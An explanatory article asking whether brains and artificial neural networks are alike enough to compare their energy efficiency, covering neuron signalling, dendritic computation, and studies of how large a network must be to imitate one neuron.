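# Are biological neurons and artificial neural networks alike enough to compare their energy efficiency?

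## Neurons, artificial units and what an efficiency comparison claims

Neurons are the cells that carry and process signals in animal brains. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, consist of much simpler artificial units, which derive from a simplified mathematical model of the neuron that two researchers proposed in 1943. This connection leads people to compare the energy use of brains and AI. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb, while the data centres that run AI draw megawatts. But some recent estimates find that a language model uses less energy per word of text than a person does. Both comparisons assume that brains and machines do work that can be counted in the same unit. Whether that is true depends on what neurons and artificial units do, and on what the person making the comparison chooses to count.

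### One signal through a neuron

The outline here is settled textbook science. Carlsmith (2020) summarizes it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

A neuron has a cell body, many branching input fibres (dendrites) and one long output fibre (the axon). Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell. These differences produce a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential, even when the cell is not sending a signal.

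Suppose another neuron releases neurotransmitter, a chemical messenger, at a synapse, the contact point between two cells. The molecules drift across a thin gap and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron's dendrite. Channels open, ions flow, and the voltage in that patch of dendrite shifts slightly, up if the synapse is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory. The shift spreads toward the cell body and combines with shifts from other synapses (dendrites also do some processing themselves). If the combined voltage reaches a threshold, voltage-sensitive channels open, ions rush in, and the cell produces a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike runs down the axon to its terminals, where it opens channels that let in calcium. The calcium can cause small sacs of neurotransmitter to merge with the membrane and empty into the gap, and the same sequence begins in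 the next cell.

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), only about 20% of spikes that reach a synapse release any neurotransmitter. The brain's operations are usually counted in synaptic events. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, so the count includes arrivals that release nothing.

Neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect of one synaptic event in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the recent activity of the two connected cells, and these changes are a large part of how a brain learns. Carlsmith points out that the basic account leaves out neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond), direct electrical junctions between cells, and a possible role for the brain's non-neuronal cells.

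### The artificial unit

An artificial unit takes in several numbers and puts out one:

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

An artificial unit multiplies each input xᵢ by its weight wᵢ, adds up the products, adds a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f. A common choice for f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

An artificial unit might have inputs of 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, weights of 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.1. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.8, −0.6 and 0.6, which sum to 0.8. Adding the bias gives 0.7, which is the output. If the middle input rises from 0.5 to 2.0, its product becomes −2.4, the total falls to −1.1 and the output is zero. The middle input, with its negative weight, behaves a little like an inhibitory synapse, and the cut-off at zero a little like a neuron's threshold. But the unit has no branches,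 no chemistry and no clock of its own, and it outputs one number per pass, whereas a neuron sends a series of spikes over time.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the ancestor of this unit in 1943. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), they treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that a network of such devices could carry out simple calculations on true and false statements. A device that switches on only when both of its inputs are on computes "and". With a lower threshold, so that one input is enough, it computes "or". In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron added a rule for adjusting the weights from examples, which "turned that model into a learning machine" (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, 2026). Present-day networks have better training methods and use smoother functions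 in place of the on-off switch, but they keep the weighted sum, and so resemble the neuron as people understood it in 1943.

### The basic counts and units

Almost every comparison uses the same three figures for the human brain: 86 billion neurons, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 20 watts of power. All three are less certain than their frequent use suggests.

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure of 86 billion neurons to a 2009 study of four men's brains. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second laboratory applied the same method to five elderly women's brains and found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. It hardly matters for energy comparisons, since the whole range spans less than a factor of two. Estimates of synapses per neuron vary much more. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale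 synaptome*, collected published figures ranging from 1,000 to about 30,000, the latter from one sample of cortex. Multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each gives 86 to 860 trillion synapses, which is roughly the range usually quoted. That tenfold uncertainty carries over to any efficiency figure that counts synaptic events.

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired engineering, puts the whole body's power at about 100 watts, which would mean about 20 watts for the brain. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) uses a lower figure of 12 watts.

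A joule is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is one joule per second, so a 20-watt brain uses about 1.7 million joules, or 0.48 kilowatt-hours, in a day. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers (numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation), and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. A multiply-accumulate, or MAC, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two FLOPs. If the running total starts from the bias, the unit in the example above needed three MACs plus a trivial check of the sign.

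Dividing operations per second by watts cancels the seconds and leaves operations per joule. Engineers usually quote this in TOPS/W, where one TOPS/W is a trillion operations per joule. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports measurements of the part of Apple's chips that handles only neural-network arithmetic. On the M5 chip, this engine performed 2,289 billion FLOPs per joule, 13 times the 175 billion of the graphics processor on the same chip. On the older M1, the advantage was 14.5-fold for a stack of convolutions (the operation at the heart of many image-recognition networks) but only fourfold for one large matrix multiplication. The ratio therefore changes by more than a factor of three with the workload, even between two circuits in one package that do the same kind of arithmetic.

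### What goes into the fraction

Every efficiency comparison uses a ratio of useful work to energy. Some papers invert the ratio. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), for example, divides power by a measure of intelligence, so the difficulty lies in defining that measure. Either way, someone has to choose what counts as a unit of work, where to draw the system boundary that determines which energy is counted, and whether to count the energy used to run the system or to train it. People who quote the result seldom state these choices.

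The unit of work can change the answer by many orders of magnitude. The three calculations below use different units but nearly the same wattage for the brain. Stiefel and Coggan warn that assigning FLOP/s to a brain may be "a mismeasurement", and use one second of brain activity simulated in biological detail as their unit. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its molecules, and scale its power use up to a human brain. They get 2.7 gigawatts, and conclude that biology is about 9 × 10^8 times more efficient (their human figures, 2.7 gigawatts against 12 watts, give a ratio nearer 2 × 10^8). *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) assigns the brain a number of machine-style operations and arrives at an advantage of between 30 and 3,000 times. Olin-Ammentorp counts synaptic events and finds that a few AI chips have already reached the bottom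 of the brain's range.

The simulation figure is the least informative of these. A computer that simulated every gear of a mechanical calculator would also seem very inefficient at addition. Stiefel and Coggan reply that a machine matching the brain would have to do the same amount of computation however it worked, but they don't demonstrate this.

The comparison also depends on the system boundary, meaning which energy use is counted. The Apple measurements subtract the power that the chip draws when idle, which is normal engineering practice. A review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine, found that effortful, goal-directed tasks add only about 5% to the brain's resting energy use. Subtracting the resting power would leave about one watt for thinking and make the brain appear about twenty times more efficient. Olin-Ammentorp instead counts all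 20 watts, on the ground that a brain cannot opt out of keeping its body alive. For machines, one can similarly count the chip alone, the server around it, or the whole data centre with its cooling.

Neurons in a dish are a more extreme case. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) trained living cultures of at most about 200,000 human neurons to steer through a simple simulated world. The box that kept each culture alive and connected drew a median of 22.7 watts, more than the usual figure for an entire human brain. At the brain's average consumption per neuron, the cells themselves would need about 50 microwatts. Whether the system is efficient therefore depends on whether one counts the power used by the cells or by the box, which differ by a factor of several hundred thousand.

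The choice between counting the energy of running and that of learning causes the most confusion in public debate. Zador and colleagues compare the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours needed to train a leading language model with the brain's 20 watts. But gigawatt-hours measure an amount of energy and watts measure a rate, so calculating a ratio requires choosing a duration. Even then, the ratio would compare the energy used to train a machine with the energy used just to run a brain. By contrast, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, counted human learning too. Altman said that training a human takes about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, as well as the evolution that came before, and proposed comparing the energy a person and an already trained model use to answer a single query.

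The likeness of neurons and units matters a great deal for any comparison that counts internal operations. Anyone who compares synaptic events per joule with MACs per joule assumes that one synaptic event does about as much useful work as one MAC. Olin-Ammentorp, who makes this comparison, calls equating the two "undoubtedly reductive". The comparison understates the brain's efficiency if a synaptic event does more useful work than a MAC, and overstates it if a synaptic event does less.

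Comparisons that count finished tasks do not need to assume that neurons and artificial units are alike. Stiefel and Coggan point out that a car is nothing like an ox, yet pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work. Similarly, if a person and a program each translate a page, we can compare the energy they use without knowing anything about dendrites. The two translations must be about equally good, though, which can be hard to establish.

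Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does, and says explicitly that the estimates do not assume the brain performs anything like FLOPs. Dividing such an estimate by the brain's 20 watts therefore gives the efficiency a computer would need to do the brain's work on the same power. This is a useful target for engineers, but it is not a measurement of the brain.

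### Three positions

Most people who write on the subject hold that the brain is far more efficient. Riaz's *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* gives the popular version, in which the brain reads, recognises and thinks on a light bulb's power, while AI needs vast infrastructure to reproduce a fraction of that. Zador and colleagues, writing after a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers, give two reasons. Ordinary computers keep memory and processor apart, and moving data between them uses far more energy than the arithmetic, whereas synapses store information where they use it. Also, only a small share of neurons is spiking at any moment, while a language model performs multiplications with billions of weights at every step. These mechanisms are real, but by themselves they don't determine the size of the gap. Wang's *How does the brain do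 more with less energy?* (2026) goes much further, suggesting that the brain runs close to the physical limit of efficiency, but this rests on one theoretical model, which also predicts a storage capacity about a thousand times higher than earlier estimates.

Others think that AI has matched or surpassed the brain's efficiency on some kinds of work. Olin-Ammentorp argues this more carefully than Altman. People talk at about 200 words a minute, which for a 20-watt brain comes to 6 joules a word, and in public benchmarks language models on standard Nvidia hardware use less. This holds only if the machine serves many users at once, so that the energy spent fetching its weights from memory is divided among them. Olin-Ammentorp also concedes that machines still need far more energy to learn. Altman, whose company sells AI queries, says that once a model is trained, "probably, AI has already caught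 up" on energy per query.

The remaining position is that the comparison has no definite meaning. Zhou and colleagues argue that FLOPS per watt cannot apply to neurons, because neurons do no floating-point arithmetic and nobody yet knows exactly how they do compute. Several of these researchers work at Cortical Labs, which makes computers out of neuron cultures, and they expect fair benchmarks to become possible as the science improves. Carlsmith makes a related point by asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. One can build a bridge from bricks, but the question "seems ill-posed" until somebody says what they want to know. This is a serious objection to operations per joule as a measure of brains, but it has much less force against joules per word. Someone who accepts all of it can still measure the energy a language model uses, estimate the energy a human translator's brain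 uses in an hour, and compare the two per word translated.

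## Dendrites: how one neuron computes more than a weighted sum

Comparing synaptic events with MACs treats each event as one weighted input to a sum. This is exact for a point neuron, a simplified model in which all inputs arrive at one spot and add together. A real neuron has synapses spread over a tree of dendrites, and the effect of a synaptic event depends on where in the tree it happens and what the neighbouring synapses are doing. A synaptic event therefore resembles a MAC less as the neuron's behaviour departs further from a weighted sum.

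Most of the evidence comes from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. A pyramidal neuron has short basal dendrites around its cell body and one long apical dendrite, which runs towards the surface of the brain and ends in thin branches called the tuft. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dendrites of one such cell in the upper layers of human cortex have a total length of about 11.6 millimetres, roughly twice the rodent figure.

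### Near and far inputs

To a first approximation a dendrite is a leaky electrical cable. Current flowing along it escapes through the membrane, so a steady voltage shrinks exponentially with distance:

V(x) = V₀ e^(−x/λ)

Here V₀ is the voltage change where the input arrives, x is the distance travelled, and λ is the length constant, the distance over which the voltage falls to 37% of its starting value. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports a λ of 195 micrometres between dendrite and cell body. At this λ, a steady change of 10 millivolts at a proximal site, 50 micrometres from the cell body, shrinks to 7.7 millivolts by the time it reaches the cell body. The same change shrinks to 1.3 millivolts from a distal site 400 micrometres away, and to less than 0.2 millivolts from 800 micrometres, close to where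 many of these dendrites end.

Brief signals fade even more because they end before the membrane has fully charged, and those from distant synapses also arrive later. Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2018), in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, built computer models of six human cells and estimated that one synaptic event raises the voltage by 12.7 millivolts in the spine (the tiny knob on the dendrite where the synapse sits) but by only 0.3 millivolts at the cell body. In their models, about 134 synapses had to be active at once for the cell to have a 50% chance of spiking.

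A weighted sum can account for distance. If a distal input arrives at an eighth of its original strength, one can multiply its weight by an eighth and keep the artificial unit's formula. But even a passive dendrite departs slightly from a weighted sum, because the current through an excitatory synapse is proportional to the difference between the local voltage and roughly zero millivolts. Each extra input to a spot that is already depolarised (raised above its resting voltage) therefore adds a little less. In the simulations in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026), inputs acting only through AMPA receptors, the ordinary fast kind, always had a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects.

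### Dendritic spikes

The larger departures come from channels in the dendrite that respond to voltage. Many excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors alongside the AMPA ones. At rest, magnesium ions plug the NMDA receptor's channel, and depolarisation drives them out. With the constants that Li and colleagues use, the unplugged fraction at a voltage of V millivolts is

G = 1 / (1 + 0.28 e^(−0.077V))

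At −75 millivolts, about the resting voltage, this comes to 1%. At −40 it is 14%. The electrical force on the ions is weaker at −40, but the current is still almost seven times larger. This creates a feedback loop in which active synapses raise the voltage, the NMDA receptors around them pass more current, and the voltage rises further. When enough neighbouring synapses are active together, the branch jumps to a high voltage and stays there for tens of milliseconds, which is called an NMDA spike. It happens most readily in thin branches, where a small current changes the voltage a lot. Eyal and colleagues estimate from models that an NMDA spike takes about 20 synapses on one branch, give or take 10, and that a human cell can have about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, against about 14 in a comparable rat cell.

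Pyramidal neurons in layer 5, deep in the cortex, can also produce calcium spikes in their dendrites. Their tufts are so far away that ordinary tuft inputs would have almost no effect on the cell body. But a strong enough input to the tuft opens many voltage-sensitive calcium channels together in the upper part of the apical dendrite. The resulting spike is large and long-lasting, and sends a substantial current down to the cell body.

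When a neuron spikes, the pulse travels down the axon and also back up into the dendrites, where it weakens with distance. In the human neurons recorded by Gidon and colleagues, these returning spikes had a length constant of 290 micrometres, so about a quarter of their height remained after 400 micrometres. A single returning spike usually fades before it can trigger a calcium spike, but a rapid series can trigger one. *Widespread and highly correlated somato-dendritic activity in cortical layer 5 neurons* (Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in slices of mouse cortex, making cells fire at 200 spikes per second triggered calcium spikes in the dendrite, while making them fire at 50 per second did not.

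A single returning spike can also set off a calcium spike if distal inputs are depolarising the tuft at the same time. Proximal inputs make the cell spike once, and that spike travels back up the apical dendrite to the calcium channels. Neither the returning spike nor the distal inputs would open enough channels alone, but together they do. The calcium spike's current flows down to the cell body and makes the cell fire again, often several times within a few milliseconds, turning the single spike into a burst. Proximal input alone tends to produce single spikes, so the next cell receives a different signal when both ends of the neuron are active together. In an artificial unit, inputs cannot affect one another before they are summed.

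### The neuron as a small network

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, proposed a compact formula for what thin branches add:

y = g(Σⱼ aⱼ s(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ))

The inner sum adds the inputs xᵢ on branch j, each multiplied by its weight wᵢⱼ. The function s is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays low for weak input, then climbs steeply and levels off. A branch's response to input has a similar shape when it produces an NMDA spike. The cell body then adds the branch outputs, each multiplied by its strength aⱼ, and the function g turns the total into a firing rate y. Each branch and the cell body therefore compute the same kind of function as an artificial unit.

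Suppose a neuron has four active inputs, each with weight 1, and each branch outputs s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−4(u−3))), where u is the branch's summed input. This function rises steeply around u = 3. If all four inputs are on one branch, its output is 0.98. If two are on one branch and two on another, each branch outputs 0.02, totaling 0.04. A point neuron would receive a total of 4 in both cases. Two neurons with identical synaptic weights can therefore respond very differently if their synapses are grouped differently across branches.

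Poirazi and colleagues tested the formula on a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The model's public record, ModelDB's *CA1 pyramidal neuron*, lists ten kinds of ion current. Poirazi's team activated dozens of synapses at high frequency in many arrangements across the apical dendrites, and the formula predicted the simulated cell's firing rate. The formula therefore summarises the simulation well, but this doesn't show that it describes a living cell. A later experiment on slices of rat cortex gave the formula some direct support. Two inputs close together on the same thin branch combined along an S-shaped curve, while inputs to different branches added together.

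The formula raises the computing power of the neuron much more than its number of operations. A cell with 10,000 synapses on 40 branches needs 10,000 MACs for the inner sums and another 40 for the outer one, an increase of 0.4%, plus 40 evaluations of s. If this were the whole story, one neuron would be worth several dozen artificial units, yet one synaptic event would still be worth about one MAC. (Deep networks trained to copy a neuron's moment-to-moment output are much larger.)

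### Exclusive-or in a single dendrite

Exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, is the standard example of a function that a single artificial unit cannot compute. Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ, where each input is 0 or 1. To compute XOR, the unit must not fire when both inputs are off and the sum is 0, so θ ≥ 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and 2θ ≥ θ because θ ≥ 0. The unit therefore also fires when both inputs are on, which XOR does not allow.

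Engineers solve this by adding a second layer. One unit computes "or", another computes "and", and a third subtracts the second result from the first. The two-layer neuron above cannot do this with excitatory inputs alone. If all its weights are positive and s and g are both increasing functions, turning on another input can never lower the output. It would need inhibition or a branch that responds less when its input gets stronger.

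Gidon and colleagues found branches of this second kind in human tissue. Surgeons had removed the tissue from 27 patients with epilepsy and three with brain tumours. The researchers cut it into slices about a third of a millimetre thick and kept them alive. They placed one electrode on the cell body of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron and another on its apical dendrite, then injected current into the dendrite and recorded the voltage at both places. Dendrites far from the cell body often produced their own spikes. Blocking calcium channels abolished these spikes but blocking sodium channels did not, so they were calcium spikes.

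The dendritic spikes were tallest when the current only just reached the threshold for producing them, and shrank as it increased. In an exponential curve fitted to 12 dendrites, spike height fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time the current rose by 39% of the threshold. Suppose each of two inputs delivers exactly the threshold current. Either input alone produces a full spike, which averaged 44 millivolts in these cells. Both together deliver twice the threshold, and the spike shrinks to e^(−1/0.39), or 8% of its full height, about 3 millivolts. With no input there is no spike. A cell body that responded only to full-sized dendritic spikes would therefore compute exclusive-or.

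It is much less clear whether the cell body responds in this way. The 12 dendrites behind that curve all came from cells whose calcium spikes stayed in the dendrite and never made the cell body fire. Calcium spikes did make the cell body fire in 17 of 37 cells. In 12 of those 17, the calcium spikes also came in series, and four of these 12 cells fired less when the researchers raised the dendritic current. One of the four spiked at 260 and 275 picoamperes but not at weaker or stronger currents. So the researchers did see the output fall in some real neurons, but in response to current from an electrode.

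The researchers demonstrated exclusive-or only in simulation. They gave a model cell two groups of 25 excitatory synapses on the same part of the apical dendrite, and used a formula to reproduce the shrinking calcium spike there. Either group alone set off a dendritic spike, but both together produced a much smaller one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses restored the larger spike, so inhibition, oddly, made the dendrite more active. Another concern is that the tissue came from patients with epilepsy or tumours and may not be typical, although the slices were taken from outside the seizure focus or tumour, and the spikes also appeared in samples from the tumour patients. Matthew Larkum, the senior researcher, said in a news item on the website of ECN, a Berlin neuroscience centre, that information was missing about how these dendrites work "when the whole brain is active".

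In November 2026, Li and colleagues put the idea to a harder test. They put the formula for the calcium spike into models of three human cells with different shapes and drove the synapses with random, lifelike spike trains. Exclusive-or appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs in every condition they repeated. Two active pathways held the dendrite at a voltage too high for it to spike, and the cell body got stuck there too. But when all the synapses in a pathway fired at the same instant, the effect disappeared because the voltage fell back too quickly. The runs show that the effect would depend heavily on the timing of the inputs, which nobody has measured for these cells in a living person. They cannot confirm that the shrinking spike matters in a brain, because it is built into the model.

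### What remains under lifelike input

Slice experiments usually activate a few synapses on an otherwise quiet cell. In a living brain, thousands of inputs arrive constantly and could mask the local effects seen in slices. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (2018), Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues investigated how much of a neuron's response can be explained only by including its dendritic branches. Nobody could record all of a neuron's inputs along with its output in a living animal, so they used a detailed simulation of a layer 2/3 cell. They adjusted its inputs, from more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses, until the voltage in its dendrites resembled recordings from mouse visual cortex. Then they switched off spikes at the simulated cell body and fitted simpler models to the voltage there.

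The simplest models, a weighted sum of the inputs with or without one nonlinear function for the whole cell, explained about 90% of the variation in voltage. Splitting the dendrites into 23 nonlinear subunits arranged in six layers raised this to 91.5%. The extra layers never added more than about two percentage points across the input rates, synchrony and clustering tested. In a simulated hippocampal cell, a second layer made a larger difference, raising the figure from just over 90% to more than 95%.

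This seriously weakens the inference from slice experiments to a neuron made of dozens of independent units. Ujfalussy and colleagues also showed how results from slice experiments may not predict a neuron's response to lifelike input. They made versions of the cell with different amounts of NMDA current. When a few neighbouring synapses fired in a regular sequence, one version amplified its inputs strongly and another just added them up, but the two responded almost identically to lifelike input.

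Active dendrites do affect the result, however. When the researchers removed all the voltage-sensitive channels from the dendrites, a weighted sum still fitted, but with very different weights. With the channels in place, each excitatory input had a larger and longer-lasting effect. So the dendrites worked mostly as an amplifier, leaving the form of the sum nearly unchanged. The neuron also sums its inputs over time. In one analysis, the effects of inputs built up over about 6 milliseconds through a fast channel and 26 through a slow one, whereas an artificial unit keeps no trace of earlier inputs.

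The 90% figure has two limitations. First, it measures voltage, and this cell spiked only once or twice a second, on rare large rises in voltage. The models with more subunits predicted those rises better, so a gain of 1.5 points in voltage might matter more for the spikes that other neurons receive. Second, the simulation leaves out the shrinking calcium spikes found in human cells because it predates their discovery.

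The same four researchers had earlier given a reason to expect nonlinear branches. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2015), in *Dendritic nonlinearities are tuned for efficient spike-based computations in cortical circuits*, compare a neuron to someone reading several weather forecasts. One forecast of snow in September looks like a mistake, a second makes it believable, and a third adds little. Sources with a common cause are best combined nonlinearly, and neurons that connect to the same cell often fire together. The researchers used recorded patterns of activity to calculate the ideal response of two types of pyramidal cell, and it matched what single branches did in slices, as long as the NMDA receptors were working. This doesn't settle how much of the nonlinearity reaches the cell body when the whole dendritic tree is active.

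### Dendrites in awake animals

Recordings from awake animals can test whether dendrites act independently of the cell body. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues used mice whose layer 5 neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell. They filmed cell bodies in the visual cortex through a window in the skull and, almost simultaneously, the apical dendrites of the same cells about 360 micrometres further up. The mice ran on a treadmill or stood still, in the dark or watching films. Dendrites were active in 156 of 157 pairs, and about 97% of the activity, weighted by the size and length of each signal, coincided with activity at the other recording site. Neither running nor the films changed this. Tests in brain slices showed that the glow in the dendrites came from dendritic spikes, since weaker voltage changes produced almost no visible glow.

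Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, measured signals further out, in the tuft. Signals in different tuft branches of the same neuron had a correlation of 0.92. Fewer than 3% of events occurred in one branch without the others, and most of those were barely large enough to count as events. Nearly all events in the tuft also appeared at the cell body, but about 40% of the events at the cell body faded before they reached the far end of the tuft, probably because the cell was spiking too slowly to trigger a calcium spike.

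Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues conclude that active dendrites are a routine part of how these cells work, and their data support this. But the same data count against the view that each branch of a neuron computes a separate result. If the whole tuft becomes active together, it looks more like one extra unit than several dozen. The recordings also cannot show whether the calcium spike or the burst starts an event, because either can cause the other.

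Calcium imaging is an imprecise way to answer this question. As Francioni and colleagues point out, in layer 5 cells the glowing proteins miss single spikes, and their signals are so slow that a large event in the whole cell can hide a small one in a single branch. Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues (2019), in *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making*, found more local structure by imaging up to 300 micrometres of continuous dendrite, with its individual spines, in the motor cortex of mice making decisions based on touch. Here too most dendritic events coincided with activity throughout the cell. But signals related to the task differed from branch to branch, and within a branch they clustered over about 10 micrometres. One would expect this clustering if neurons grouped related synapses together, which would be an advantage under the two-layer formula, but it doesn't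 establish that the groups changed the cell's output.

To show that an animal uses its dendrites, researchers have to interfere with them. The review *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* describes an experiment by Takahashi and colleagues in which mice learned to report faint touches to a whisker. Calcium signals in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells predicted which borderline touches a mouse would detect. Altering the activity of these dendrites with drugs or light shifted the mice's detection threshold, and boosting it with light also made them report touches that had not happened. The dendrites therefore affected what the animals did, at least in this task. The experiment changed the activity of apical dendrites as a whole, so it supports their role as an amplifier of inputs to the cell. It did not test whether single branches compute separately, and nobody has yet observed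 a dendrite computing exclusive-or in a living brain.

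## How large an artificial network is needed to imitate one neuron

The two-layer formula predicts a neuron's firing rate, but other neurons receive individual spikes, whose timing is harder to predict. Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem trained artificial networks to copy a neuron's output spike by spike, to find out how large a network had to be to succeed. Press accounts took the result to mean that each neuron in the brain is itself a deep network, one with many layers of units between input and output. If that were right, counting a synaptic event as one MAC would enormously understate the brain's work.

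### Copying a rat neuron millisecond by millisecond

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, copied a simulated cell because a simulation gives every input and output exactly. They used an existing model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from the part of the rat's cortex that handles touch. The model divides the dendrites into 639 segments and includes 12 kinds of ion channel. Each segment had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 inputs. The researchers sent random spikes to all of them, at rates that drifted over time. The cell produced about one spike per second from about 16,000 synaptic events per second, equivalent to the input from 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second.

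The artificial network received the same input spikes. For every millisecond, it had to output the probability of a spike and the voltage at the cell body. The successful design was a temporal convolutional network. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs over a stretch of recent time, using the same weights at every moment.

The researchers scored the spike predictions by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a randomly chosen millisecond without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect copy gives 1. A network can score very close to 1 and still make many errors, because 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds contain no spike. At the threshold the researchers chose for their examples, the network predicted a spike in 0.2% of the milliseconds without one, or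 about two false alarms for each real spike. But a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as both a miss and a false alarm, so the measure heavily penalizes predictions that are nearly right.

Beniaguev and colleagues first tried the method on a point neuron with 100 synapses, which leaks voltage over time and spikes when its voltage reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) copied it with an AUC of 0.997. The pyramidal cell was much harder to copy. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached 0.977, and it took seven layers of 128 units to reach 0.991. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021), the version published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021 gives the requirement as five to eight layers.

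The researchers then removed the NMDA receptors, which let neighbouring inputs amplify one another, and left only the ordinary fast receptors at the excitatory synapses. They raised the input rates to keep the cell firing about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units could then imitate the cell, with an AUC of 0.991. The dendrites still had their calcium channels and occasionally produced calcium spikes, so these had not made the cell hard to imitate. The small network's weights for synapses on the apical tuft were almost zero, so without NMDA receptors the tuft's inputs were of almost no use for predicting when the cell would spike. A single hidden unit still failed, so even the simplified cell was more complex than a leaky point neuron.

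This is good evidence that NMDA receptors make the simulated cell's input-output function more complicated. It's weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a brain, because the simulated inputs were random and spread evenly over the dendritic tree. Real inputs may arrive in clusters, which could increase the receptors' effect, or they may follow patterns that make the output easier to predict.

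A page from the researchers' own institute, ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, equates one neuron with 600 to 900 artificial point neurons, roughly the number in five to seven layers of 128 units. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) suggests thinking of many of the brain's neurons as deep networks with five to eight layers each. But one neuron could not learn everything that a seven-layer network can. Training can change the weights in every layer of an ordinary deep network, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues point out that learning in the neuron would change only the first layer, where the synapses are. The later layers would stay fixed because they represent the physics of the cell.

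### The same cell with a few thousand parameters

A convolutional network is an inefficient way to imitate a neuron whose voltage leaks away, as the test on the point neuron shows. The point neuron's voltage decays exponentially, at a rate set by one number, the time constant. The convolutional network has no time constant, so it learned a separate weight for each synapse at each of the preceding 80 milliseconds. For 100 synapses, that makes 8,000 weights to imitate a neuron defined by 100 weights, a time constant and a threshold.

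Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, built an imitator that leaks by design. Their ELM neuron has a set of memory units, each holding one number that fades slowly unless something renews it. In every time step, a small network with one hidden layer takes in the synaptic inputs and the current memory values, and computes a proposed change Δm for each memory unit. The unit then updates its value m:

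m(new) = κ m(old) + λ(1 − κ) Δm, where κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Δt is the length of the step, τ is the unit's timescale, and λ is a constant that sets how strongly new input counts. If τ is 25 milliseconds, κ is 0.96, so the unit loses 4% of its value every millisecond. It has 37% left after 25 milliseconds and less than 2% after 100 milliseconds. A unit with a τ of 150 milliseconds still has about half its value after 100 milliseconds. The output is a weighted sum of the memory values. Training adjusts the timescales along with the weights, so the model can retain an input for a tenth of a second without storing a weight for each millisecond.

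Spieler and colleagues trained their model on the data that Beniaguev's team had released, and set an AUC of 0.991 as the standard for a good copy. The convolutional network had needed about 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) to reach it. A long short-term memory network, an older general-purpose design that also carries information from step to step, needed 266,000, and the ELM neuron needed 53,000. A branched version of the ELM neuron first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses on each of 45 branches, then passes only the 45 totals to the small network. With 15 memory units and 5,329 parameters, it reached 0.9915 and also predicted the voltage better than the convolutional network.

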